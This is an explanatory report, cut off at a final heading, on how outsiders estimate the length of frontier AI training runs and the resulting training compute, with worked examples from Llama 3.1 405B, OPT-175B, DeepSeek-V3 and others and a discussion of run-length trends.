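# Inferring from outside when a frontier AI training run started, paused and ended

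## How run length enters an estimate of training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Analysts use it to measure a model's scale, since models tend to improve as developers put more compute into them, and some laws impose duties tied to models above a set amount. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the training compute of Grok 3, released by the company xAI in February 2025, at roughly 4e26 FLOP, or a 4 followed by 26 zeros.

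One modern AI chip would take about thirty thousand years to do that much work. Developers therefore use training clusters, which are large groups of chips with fast network links, so that all of them can work on one model. Pretraining, usually the first and longest stage, teaches the model to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. A run can last for months. To estimate its compute, an outsider usually has to know how long it lasted, which developers seldom disclose. EPRI observes that start dates in particular are generally not public.

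### The formula

There is one way of estimating compute that does not involve time at all. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the institute's database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb for language models: multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training examples and by the number of passes over them, then multiply by six. Epoch AI prefers this method where the figures exist. Where a developer keeps them secret, what remains is the hardware:

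compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × active training time

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains how to multiply the same factors using information from research papers. Each factor needs some care.

The peak rate comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which is easy to misread. NVIDIA lists its H100, for some years the standard training chip, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and that training runs generally do not use. Without it, the rate is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, or about 989 trillion (9.89e14). The rate doubles with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and most frontier runs now use them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database. Because the same chips can perform twice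 as many operations in the same number of days with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, an estimate has to state which format it assumes.

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines the usual measure as the number of tokens (pieces of text) the cluster processes per second, multiplied by the compute each token requires and divided by the peak rate. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs and EPRI gives 30–40%. Recent runs can fall well below that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips in steady operation, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

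Active training time is the part of the run in which training makes progress. It excludes pauses, so it is shorter than the calendar span, the time from the first training step to the last. The two Beam figures show how easily an analyst can count a loss twice or miss it. The 18% is an average over all the steps that the cluster executed, including slow ones, so it applies to all the time spent executing steps. The 21% describes only steady running, so an analyst who uses it has to subtract time for the warm-ups. If a developer quotes an average over the whole calendar span, that average already accounts for the pauses, and subtracting them from the time would count them twice.

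Sometimes a developer or cloud company reports GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each was in use. An analyst can then estimate compute without knowing the run's dates.

### Starting from power instead of chips

Outsiders often know a site's electricity supply better than they know what is inside it. Since each chip needs a fairly predictable amount of power, the supply can stand in for the chip count:

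compute = (site power ÷ site power per chip) × peak rate per chip × utilisation × active training time

The power per chip includes much more than the chip's own draw. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but a server with eight of them, plus CPUs, memory and fans, is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per H100. EPRI estimates that larger clusters need about 1,500 watts per H100, so the 150 megawatts of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis correspond to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by an overhead for the server and by 1.14 for other computing equipment, then adds 20–40% for cooling and electrical losses. With the 20% allowance, this gives about 1,740 watts per H100, or 86,000 chips for the same 150 megawatts. An estimate of training compute is therefore uncertain in the number of chips as well as in the length of the run.

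The estimate also depends on whether the power figure is a capacity or a measurement. Large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the draw of a working H100 at about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, compared with the rated 1,275 watts. The number of chips is therefore a capacity divided by the rated wattage, or a meter reading divided by the working wattage. Dividing a meter reading by the rated wattage would give too few chips.

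Power also doesn't determine the other factors in the estimate. When memory is the bottleneck, chips can look busy while doing little useful arithmetic. A run may also use only part of a site, and the site's chips move to other work when the run ends because they are too expensive to leave idle. Without evidence that one run used the whole site, an estimate based on power gives only an upper bound on that run's compute, and the active time has to come from other evidence.

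### A worked example

Take 100,000 H100s that train with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0e19 FLOP per second,

and, with 86,400 seconds in a day, about 3.4e24 FLOP a day. The cluster reaches 1e26 FLOP after 29 days of active training. After 90 days it has done 3.1e26, and after 165 days 5.6e26. In GPU-hours these are about 70 million, 216 million and 396 million.

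Suppose an outsider knows everything about this cluster except the dates, and can only narrow the run's length to between 90 and 165 days. The highest compute estimate is then 1.8 times the lowest. Because the formula multiplies duration by the other terms, a duration that is 20% too long makes the compute estimate 20% too high. An error of a given number of days therefore matters more in a short run. Ten days is a third of a 29-day run but only 6% of a 165-day run.

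A wrong assumption about utilisation can distort the estimate as much as a wrong run length. An analyst who assumed 40% utilisation for a run that achieved 21% would overstate the compute by a factor of 1.9, slightly more than by mistaking 90 days for 165. But utilisation at least has a usual range. When it is the only assumption in an estimate, Epoch AI normally rates the result "Confident", meaning within a factor of 3. Estimates that rest on plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware are typically rated "Speculative", meaning within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, for which the run length and hardware come from secondhand reports.

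The length of the last comparable run has been a poor substitute for an unknown run length, because runs have been getting longer. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018, the training time of the largest models grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the number of chips by 1.7 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Longer runs thus supplied about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. While that trend held, using the previous year's duration would have made a compute estimate about a third too low.

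The formula can also be solved for the number of chips. Parshall estimates that a secret project with 740 days would need roughly 20,000 H100s to reach 1e27 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. A small cluster can complete a large run given enough time, so the size of a site does not by itself limit the compute of a run.

The example assumes a constant number of chips, but clusters often grow while they are in use. xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, and EPRI notes that it is unclear how many were running when the company trained Grok 4. If the cluster grows during a run, the analyst has to calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. Overlooking a week at the end of such a run leaves out more compute than overlooking a week at the beginning.

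Clusters have also grown a great deal since mid-2024, when the leading size was 100,000 H100s. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. GPT-4's own run took 90 to 100 days. At that site, an error of four days in a run's length would change the compute estimate by about three times the compute used to train GPT-4. For xAI's Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. On the assumptions of the example, such a site passes 1e26 FLOP in just over two days. A run of several months there would far exceed that amount, so exact dates are needed only to estimate by how much.

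### From uncertain dates to a range of durations

Evidence about a run seldom yields a date. It yields limits: training cannot have begun before the chips arrived, say, or must have ended by the time the model went on sale. With an earliest and a latest possible date for the start, and the same for the end, the limits on the calendar span follow:

shortest span = earliest end − latest start

longest span = latest end − earliest start

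Suppose a run started between 1 March and 31 March and ended between 29 June and 13 August. The shortest span, from 31 March to 29 June, is 90 days, and the longest, from 1 March to 13 August, is 165 days. The 75-day difference is the sum of the 30 days of uncertainty about the start and the 45 days of uncertainty about the end. The two uncertainties generally add in this way, so narrowing either one by a day narrows the range of possible run lengths by a day.

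Subtracting pauses from the span then gives active training time. The total length of the pauses is usually uncertain too, so the minimum is the shortest span minus the longest plausible total, and the maximum is the longest span minus the shortest plausible total. If pauses totaled between 5 and 15 days, active training lasted from 75 to 160 days, which comes to 2.6e26 to 5.5e26 FLOP on the example cluster.

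These are outer limits, and the values between them are not necessarily equally likely. The run length reaches either limit only if the start and end dates fall at opposite ends of their windows. If the latest possible start is later than the earliest possible end, subtracting the start from the end gives a negative number, which means only that the dates set no minimum run length.

Much public evidence can only set a maximum on the length of a run. The arrival of chips gives the earliest date a run could have started on that cluster, and a product release gives the latest date it could have ended. To establish a minimum, an observer needs evidence that the same run was under way on two different dates. Such evidence is harder to get, and the difficulty depends a lot on who the observer is.

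### Three observers

Members of the public, here including journalists and research groups such as Epoch AI, work from what anyone can obtain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the methods for finding AI facilities into information gathering, from documents, sales records and human sources, and physical detection, for instance by satellite. Members of the public can use the openly available part of both. They can try to establish between which dates the run could have taken place, and hence its maximum and minimum length. This length is a calendar span, and short pauses within it will mostly escape notice, so they have to assume how much time the pauses took up.

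A regulator who receives a report has to decide whether to believe the compute figure in it. The report may come from the developer or from the cloud company that rents out the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues that cloud companies should report how much compute their customers use. The regulator asks whether the stated duration fits the stated compute and hardware, and when the running total passed a legal threshold. The formula can be used to check the fit. A developer who reported 3e26 FLOP from 30 days on 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers would be claiming 117% utilisation, which is impossible. With 8-bit numbers the figure would be 59%, which is possible but high enough to justify a further question.

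An inspector with instruments on site can test whether training is under way at a given moment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies an inspector who has a power meter outside the operator's control and uses each five minutes of readings to test whether the site is running its declared work or an undeclared training run. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undeclared runs that operators made no attempt to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1% (how often it reports an undeclared run when there is none). Added up over weeks, such results approximate active training time, and a long enough pause shows as a gap. However, measurements at a real site with many chips have not yet confirmed the simulations, and the meter does not reveal which model the chips are training.

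Some proposals, such as the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously verify on site how declared clusters use their chips. An inspector who arrives in the middle of a run can tell from the first positive reading that training had begun by then, but not how much earlier it began. For the earlier weeks, the inspector depends on the operator's own records of the run, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists among the things that inspectors should examine.

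## What counts as the start, a pause and the end of a run

An operator's records can contain several dates that could count as the start of a run, and several that could count as its end. The choice among them can change the run's length by a factor of two or more. Meta's unusually detailed accounts of two language models show why. It trained OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, in late 2021, and released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion, in July 2024. Both training runs were small compared with those of 2026, but few developers of larger models have disclosed as much.

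### From trial runs to release

Development begins with trial runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its flagship model by first training many small ones, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. None of these runs used more than 1e22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the 3.8e25 FLOP that Meta had budgeted for the main run. Together, though, experiments can in some cases take ten times the resources of training the final model, according to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Dating the run from the first experiment would therefore measure a whole research programme, and most of that computing does not train the released model.

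The start of OPT-175B is harder to date. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes that draw on Meta's 114-page project logbook, describes how the team tested its code and data on a smaller model and wasted some early runs because of a bug. The team then began full-scale training in run 11, but abandoned it after finding serious problems. The released model came from a new series of runs numbered 12. An outsider would have had trouble telling run 11 from run 12, since both were full-scale jobs by the same team. A long pause between them is also unlikely, because the team estimated that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour and tried to keep them busy.

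For most purposes, the best start date is the date of the first training step whose result the released model inherits, which rules out the trial runs and run 11. This step can be hard to see from outside. Judging by the order in which the Llama paper lists its stages, the 405B model probably started on 8,192 chips and later moved to 16,384. Anyone who dated the start from the move to 16,384 chips would have put it too late.

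Pretraining for Llama 3.1 405B had three stages, and the last step of any of them could be counted as the end of the run. The first stage, by far the longest, used sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. Meta then trained the model on about 800 billion tokens in longer sequences, up to 128,000 tokens each. At six operations per parameter per token, this second stage took about 5% of the run's compute, or at least three and a half days on 16,384 chips. The final stage was annealing, in which Meta gave extra weight to very high-quality data while reducing the size of the model's updates to zero. The paper gives the length of annealing as 40 million tokens, which would be fewer than three training steps and may be a misprint. Even a thousand times as many tokens would have taken only about four hours. For this model, the choice among the three endings changes the run's length by only a few days. The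 difference would be larger for a developer that spends more of its compute on late stages.

Post-training followed in six rounds. In each, people compared answers from the latest models, and Meta used their preferences to train the next version. The rounds used little computing. One part of each, in which the model learns from example answers, took at most 9,000 steps, against 1.2 million in the schedule for pretraining. But Meta collected new human judgements for every round, so the rounds probably took a long time for the amount of computing they used. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning instead has no fixed stock of text that runs out at the end of the stage, so it has to decide when to stop.

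Outsiders often know only the release date for certain out of these dates, and it can come long after the last training step. OPT-175B finished pretraining in January 2022 and came out in May.

### Checkpoints and interruptions

A job on thousands of chips can stop at almost any time and continue later from a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and whatever else the software needs to carry on, such as its position in the data and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Saving one is quick. In the Llama run, each chip had between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes to save. If all 16,384 chips had saved the maximum, about 66 terabytes in total, the save would have taken about half a minute, because Meta's storage system could take in 2 terabytes a second.

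When a chip fails, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. The lost work is on average half the interval between checkpoints. If a developer saves every 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes to restart, the run loses an average of 15 minutes per failure.

The chips in a large run work in step, so a single failure can halt them all. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual work. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, the average loss was less than 17 minutes per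 interruption.

The 54 days cover only a sample of the Llama run, but secondhand accounts can obscure this. A talk on sam.onl (2026) lists them beside the three and a half months that another model, BLOOM-176B, trained on 384 chips, as though both figures were run lengths. An analyst who treated 54 days as the whole Llama run and assumed the speed that Meta reports for 16,384 chips would underestimate the run's compute by about 20%.

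Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts of the OPT-175B training run over two months, on a cluster of 992 chips. Each time, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team replaced more than 100 machines in all, and inferred from this that at least 70 more restarts had happened automatically.

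How much time this took depends on which length one accepts for the run. *OPT 175B*, a reference page about the model, dates the training from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days with both ends included. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has given 56 days, and the page does not explain the seven-day difference. Perhaps only the longer figure includes the abandoned run 11. Epoch AI's table of training times lists only 33 days. Dividing the model's 4.3e23 FLOP by the speed of the cluster, at 147 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, gives almost exactly the same length, 34 days on 992 chips or 33 on the 1,024 that some accounts give.

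According to the reference page, the job was running for only 52–59% of the time. The true share was probably higher, because 147 trillion is the best speed Zhang and colleagues report, and the same work takes longer at any lower speed. Still, if restarts accounted for the whole difference between 33 and 63 days, each of the roughly 105 restarts would have taken about seven hours. The Llama run stopped five times as often but lost a much smaller share of its time. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor guide to the time lost unless an analyst also knows how quickly the developer recovers.

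Some restarts also discard completed training. When OPT-175B's loss (the measure of its prediction errors) began to grow out of control, the team lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. The discarded steps had used electricity and chip time but contributed nothing to the released model. An estimate of training compute based on hardware and time can therefore be higher than one based on parameters and training data, even when every input is correct, because only the first includes the discarded steps.

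An analyst also needs a rule for which stops count as pauses. Power readings alone do not provide one, because power dips constantly during normal training. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the dips from checkpoints, restarts and faults at one every few minutes in large jobs, in addition to the dips between training steps. Stops of minutes are too short and frequent to date individually, so it is simplest to treat them as lower average utilisation. Stops of a day or more are worth subtracting from the calendar span, unless the utilisation figure already accounts for them.

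A pause can also look exactly like an end. The saved checkpoint remains after the chips stop, so the developer can resume after ten minutes or half a year, on the same machines or on others. The OPT team moved to a newer version of its training software partway through its run. A run can also move to newer chips, though it may lose some efficiency if the developer designed the model around the old ones. If activity falls at one site and rises at another, the same run may have moved between them.

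### Three lengths for Llama 3.1 405B

GPU-hours avoid some of these difficulties, but converting them back into days creates others. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (a short technical description) that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. Spread over 16,384 chips, this is 1,882 hours, or 78 days. Epoch AI's table lists 89 days for the same model, without showing how that figure was derived.

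Both figures could be right. On 8,192 chips each day uses only half as many GPU-hours, so a run that began on the smaller number lasts longer than 78 days. If the run spent *x* days on 8,192 chips and *y* days on 16,384, then

*x* + *y* = 89

*x* ÷ 2 + *y* = 78.4

which gives about 21 days on the smaller number and 68 on the larger. This split fits the figures without being the only one that could. If the GPU-hours leave out periods when the chips stood idle, long pauses would open the same gap.

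A third length comes from the compute. In the main stage on 16,384 chips, each chip achieved about 400 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the cluster would need 67 days to perform 3.8e25 FLOP. If useful training took up 90% of the elapsed time, the run would take 75 days, close to the 78 from the model card. Slower periods could account for the difference, and so could post-training, because the card gives the total GPU time for training each model without dividing it by stage.

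The choice matters when the analyst converts days back into compute. At 400 trillion FLOP per second on 16,384 chips, 78 days yield 4.4e25 FLOP and 89 days yield 5.0e25, which is a third above the correct figure of 3.8e25. The GPU-hours give 3.8e25 only at a lower speed of 342 trillion, or 35% utilisation, whereas Meta reports 38–43% for steady running. Both percentages are right, because the 35% averages over all the hours on the model card and Meta's range covers only the hours in which training ran steadily.

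### Schedules with and without a planned end

Whether a run has an intended length at all depends on its learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the beginning, during a warm-up, and lower it later so that the model can settle. In a cosine schedule the fall follows half a wave of the cosine function:

rate at step *t* = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(π*t* ÷ *T*))

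Here *T* is the total number of steps, which the developer has to choose in advance. Halfway through, the learning rate is still about half its peak, so stopping there would miss most of the fine adjustments. After step *T* the rate is so low that further training changes little, and raising it again can undo some of what the model has learned.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta set *T* at 1.2 million steps. Each step processed 8 million tokens or fewer for the first 2.87 trillion tokens and 16 million after that, so the full schedule covers about 16.3 trillion tokens. This is close to the 16.55 trillion that Meta had estimated, from small trial runs, to be the best amount for its compute budget. The model card gives the actual total only as roughly 15 trillion, so it is unclear whether the run reached its last scheduled step.

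Someone who obtained the settings of such a run would know how much training the developer intended but not the end date, because steps take longer on fewer chips and every failure causes a delay. The developer may also change the plan. OPT-175B's learning rate was scheduled to fall in a straight line over 300 billion tokens, but Zhang and colleagues changed it several times during training to keep the model stable. The long-sequence stage of Llama 3.1 405B had no fixed duration. Meta increased the sequence length in six increments, moving on from each when the model had recovered its scores on short texts and could find a hidden item in long ones.

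With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the developer does not have to choose *T* at the start. After the warmup, the learning rate stays constant for as long as the developer likes, then falls during a comparatively short final phase. The developer can begin that phase from any checkpoint, and more than once. Suppose that on day 60 a company copies its model, spends 6 days lowering the learning rate on the copy, and releases the result. It then trains the original at the constant rate for another 40 days and lowers the rate over a further 10. The first model took 66 days of training and the second took 110. These add up to 176 days, but the cluster ran for only 116, because both models share the first 60.

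With this kind of schedule, a run may have no planned end for an outsider to discover. The developer can extend it while results keep improving, or cut it short if a competitor releases a better model. Even a truthful end date from the developer might be only a forecast.

### Chained runs

The branching example is a simple case of chained runs, in which each run continues from a checkpoint of an earlier one. Another case is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished base model on more text, for instance to add recent knowledge or improve its programming. This can begin months after the original run stopped. A developer may also post-train one base model several times and sell the results under different names. Outsiders can sometimes find signs of a shared base in the models themselves.

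In such cases the last run can be a small fraction of the whole. Suppose that pretraining a base model took 90 days and 3e26 FLOP, and that three later releases each added 10 days and 0.3e26 FLOP. Each release took 3.3e26 FLOP in total, but its last run lasted only 10 days. Adding up the three releases gives 9.9e26 FLOP, although the developer used only 3.9e26, because the base is counted three times. An analyst therefore has to count the base in full when describing a single model, but only once when adding up a developer's compute use.

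Epoch AI's trend in training times excludes models that developers fine-tuned from an existing base, and its list of models above 1e25 FLOP does not count variants of Llama 3.1 405B separately. These choices are sensible for counting large pretraining runs, but excluding fine-tuned models means that a series of later runs on one base could grow long without appearing in the trend.

The longest run in Epoch AI's table, at 296 days, is that of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Throughout that time, OpenAI kept changing the system's network and training settings and adapted it to new versions of the game, while keeping what the system had already learned. This was a single run of about ten months if a run continues for as long as the learned parameters survive, but a series of much shorter runs if every substantial change begins a new one.

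OpenAI later trained a new version from the beginning with the final design, which needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. The 296 days are therefore a poor measure of how long the final design takes to train. But OpenAI could not have done the short run first, because it arrived at the final design during the long one. The 296 days are the better measure of how long the system took to develop.

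A developer can also train a model on live use by collecting people's reactions to it, training on them, releasing the updated version and repeating the cycle every few days or hours. Each version has a last training step, but the overall process doesn't end until the developer abandons it. The length of training is well defined only up to a particular version, so a figure for it means little without the version it refers to.

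### Which definition to use

OPT-175B is a convenient test, because enough of its dates are public to compare several answers to the question of how long it took.

| Purpose | What to measure | Answer for OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a model's compute from hardware | Active training time over every stage and chained run that the model inherits | About 33 days at the best reported speed |
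| Matching a run to activity at a site | Calendar span, with false starts and trial runs included | 63 days or more |
| Judging how soon a developer could produce a similar model | Time from the first full-scale step to release | About six months |

The compute formula requires active training time. Using OPT-175B's 63 calendar days and its highest reported speed would give a compute estimate almost twice the true figure.

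Evidence about a site requires the broader definition, because a busy cluster looks much the same whether or not the work ends up in a released model. In the logbook's case, that definition could cover the full three months for which the team had about 1,000 chips, although pretraining the released model took at most 63 days of that time.

If a legal duty depends on the total compute behind a model, a regulator has to add up the compute from every run in the chain. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing one long run into several. An inspector enforcing a temporary ban on training can ignore most of these distinctions, because any training during the ban is a violation, whichever run it belongs to.

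Published lists of training times mix definitions, so these need checking before a run is compared with earlier models. Epoch AI's figure of 33 days for OPT-175B leaves out nearly all the interruptions. Its figure of 117 days for BLOOM-176B appears to be a calendar span, because it is slightly longer than the three and a half months given in the talk on sam.onl. By these figures, BLOOM-176B took three and a half times as long as OPT-175B. But OPT-175B's own calendar span was 63 days, and BLOOM-176B took less than twice that.

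## How long runs have lasted and how long they can sensibly be

An observer who knows only that a leading developer is training a large language model can still roughly estimate how long the run will last. Past runs show what lengths are usual. There is also an economic argument that runs beyond a certain length waste money, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. Together these give a prior, the range of lengths to consider plausible before seeing any evidence about the run itself.

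### Published run lengths

Epoch AI's table of training times covers models published from 2010 to July 2025. Only six of them took more than 1e25 FLOP to train. They appear below with Google's PaLM, the largest 2022 model in Epoch's table.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | Google | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 |
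| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1e25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8e25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 |

Epoch AI's table mixes run lengths that developers disclosed with ones that analysts estimated. Google published timings for PaLM, NVIDIA published them for Nemotron-4 340B, and Meta published GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The figure for GPT-4 comes from secondhand reports. The round figures of 100 days for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 90 days for Grok 3 are estimates, and the 104 days for Mistral Large is probably one too.

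The six largest models all took between 89 and 104 days, although their compute differs by a factor of 32. Some of this agreement may be artificial, because analysts tend to assume that an undisclosed run lasted about as long as the known ones, so later estimates can repeat an early consensus of about three months. The compute column doesn't provide a check either. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 3.1e26 FLOP in 90 days, which is close to the figure for Grok 3, but this match is not evidence of a 90-day run if the compute estimate itself assumed 90 days.

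The longest language-model runs in the table produced much smaller models. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and 3.8e24 FLOP. EXAONE 4.0, which LG published in July 2025, took 133 days and 2.7e24 FLOP. OpenAI used more than five times as much compute for GPT-4 as the institute used for Falcon-180B, in about half the time. The longest runs probably took so long because their developers had fewer chips, so an observer should expect longer runs from a developer that has few chips for the amount of training it plans.

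### DeepSeek-V3 and other recent disclosures

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is missing from the table, but its length can be calculated. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market):

2,664,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,301 hours ≈ 54 days

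DeepSeek also states that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 55 days, the same answer apart from rounding. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, which brings the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days.

The division gives a minimum, because it assumes that all 2,048 chips worked on the run the whole time. DeepSeek also writes that pretraining took less than two months, which gives a maximum. The run therefore lasted between 54 and about 61 days. The limits are close partly because little went wrong. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

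Dividing a run's GPU-hours by its maximum number of chips underestimates its length if the number of chips varied. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model whose pretraining took roughly 235,000 GPU-hours on at most 512 chips. This calculation gives 19 days, but the run lasted about 23, so an average of only about 425 chips were working. The error can be much larger if part of the run used a far smaller cluster. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developer moved a smaller model, Trinity Mini, from a 64-chip cluster to a 512-chip one during training. If that run had used only a tenth of its GPU-hours on the smaller cluster, it would have lasted 1.7 times as long as division by 512 gives.

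Dividing GPU-hours by cluster size is close to useless for estimating how long post-training takes. DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training would take two and a half hours on the full cluster. EngGPT2's post-training used slightly less, about 4,000 GPU-hours, but took around ten days because it ran on only a few dozen chips at a time. If EngGPT2's four training stages ran one after another, pretraining took 93% of the GPU-hours but only 56% of the roughly 41 days. A run length that covers only pretraining can therefore give a nearly correct compute estimate but a badly wrong end date for training as a whole.

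The shortest recent large run comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company trained its model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, using tens of thousands of chips. The model uses about 27 billion of its parameters for each token, so the run took about 3.2e24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The same rule gives 3.3e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which took almost twice as long to train. Meituan had at least five times as many chips, so its chips were probably slower or worked less efficiently. Meituan also reports that the system was available 98.48% of the time, so faults stopped training for only about 11 hours in the month. The calendar span and the active training time are therefore nearly the same, unlike in the OPT-175B run of 2021.

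### Who still publishes

Such disclosures have become rarer. Epoch AI's table has 30 models from 2022 and 28 from 2023, but only 10 from 2024 and 3 from 2025. Part of the drop may come from delay in adding new models, but disclosures about the largest runs have also become rarer. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Given how much clusters have grown, developers have very probably done larger runs since, but they have not published enough for anyone to say how large.

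Commercial rivalry is the main reason labs give for disclosing so little. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post disclosing how well OpenAI's base models predict text, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that such figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Even these unusual disclosures help little in estimating run lengths. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's figures against the models' release dates, which don't show how long each model trained.

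Outside evaluators with special access may learn more, but they cannot always share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

The runs with known lengths are a biased sample. They over-represent open developers, academic groups and companies with modest clusters, and under-represent the developers whose runs matter most. They also leave out runs that a developer abandoned or folded into a later model. It is hard to say whether this makes the average too long or too short, because smaller clusters lengthen a run of given compute, but smaller developers also use less compute in their runs, which shortens them.

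### The trend since 2020

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, estimated that run lengths have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Their sample was the 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they came out and had a known or estimated run length. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of run length against publication date. To test how much the estimate depended on particular models, they repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, and 90% of the results fell between 1.3 and 1.5.

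The growth rate depends on which models are included. Epoch AI found that run lengths grew about 1.5 times a year among the largest models of every kind since 2018, but this estimate is less certain, with 80% of resamples between 1.37 and 1.71. Among all notable models since 2010, excluding fine-tuned ones, the rate is only 1.2 times a year, so run lengths have grown faster at the frontier than elsewhere.

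These intervals describe uncertainty about the slope, which is much smaller than the differences between individual runs. For 2023, Epoch AI's table lists 21 days for Meta's LLaMA-65B, 48 for Amazon Titan, 72 for Llama 2-70B and 180 for Falcon-180B. Even someone who knew the trend exactly could be wrong about the length of a particular run by a factor of two or three.

Run lengths may also not follow a straight line. Training took 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 32 for Megatron-Turing NLG and 38 for Gopher in late 2021, 64 for PaLM in 2022, and 95 for GPT-4, a sixfold increase in under three years. In the two years after GPT-4, run lengths for models above 1e25 FLOP hardly changed. If they had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice the length in the table. The plateau is based on few models, and analysts' assumptions may have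 produced part of it, but it is a good reason not to extend the line without further evidence.

Emberson and Edelman's central estimate is that the trend will reach their economic limit of 8.6 months in May 2027. If run lengths grow 1.4 times a year up to that date, a typical frontier run would have lasted about four months in February 2025 and would last seven and a half months in December 2026. The February 2025 figure is already a month too long for Grok 3. In a forum post, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) writes that outside estimates of the largest runs are usually three to four months, about half the December 2026 figure. That is only one person's impression of other people's estimates, but it fits the plateau better than the trend.

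### Why a run can be too long

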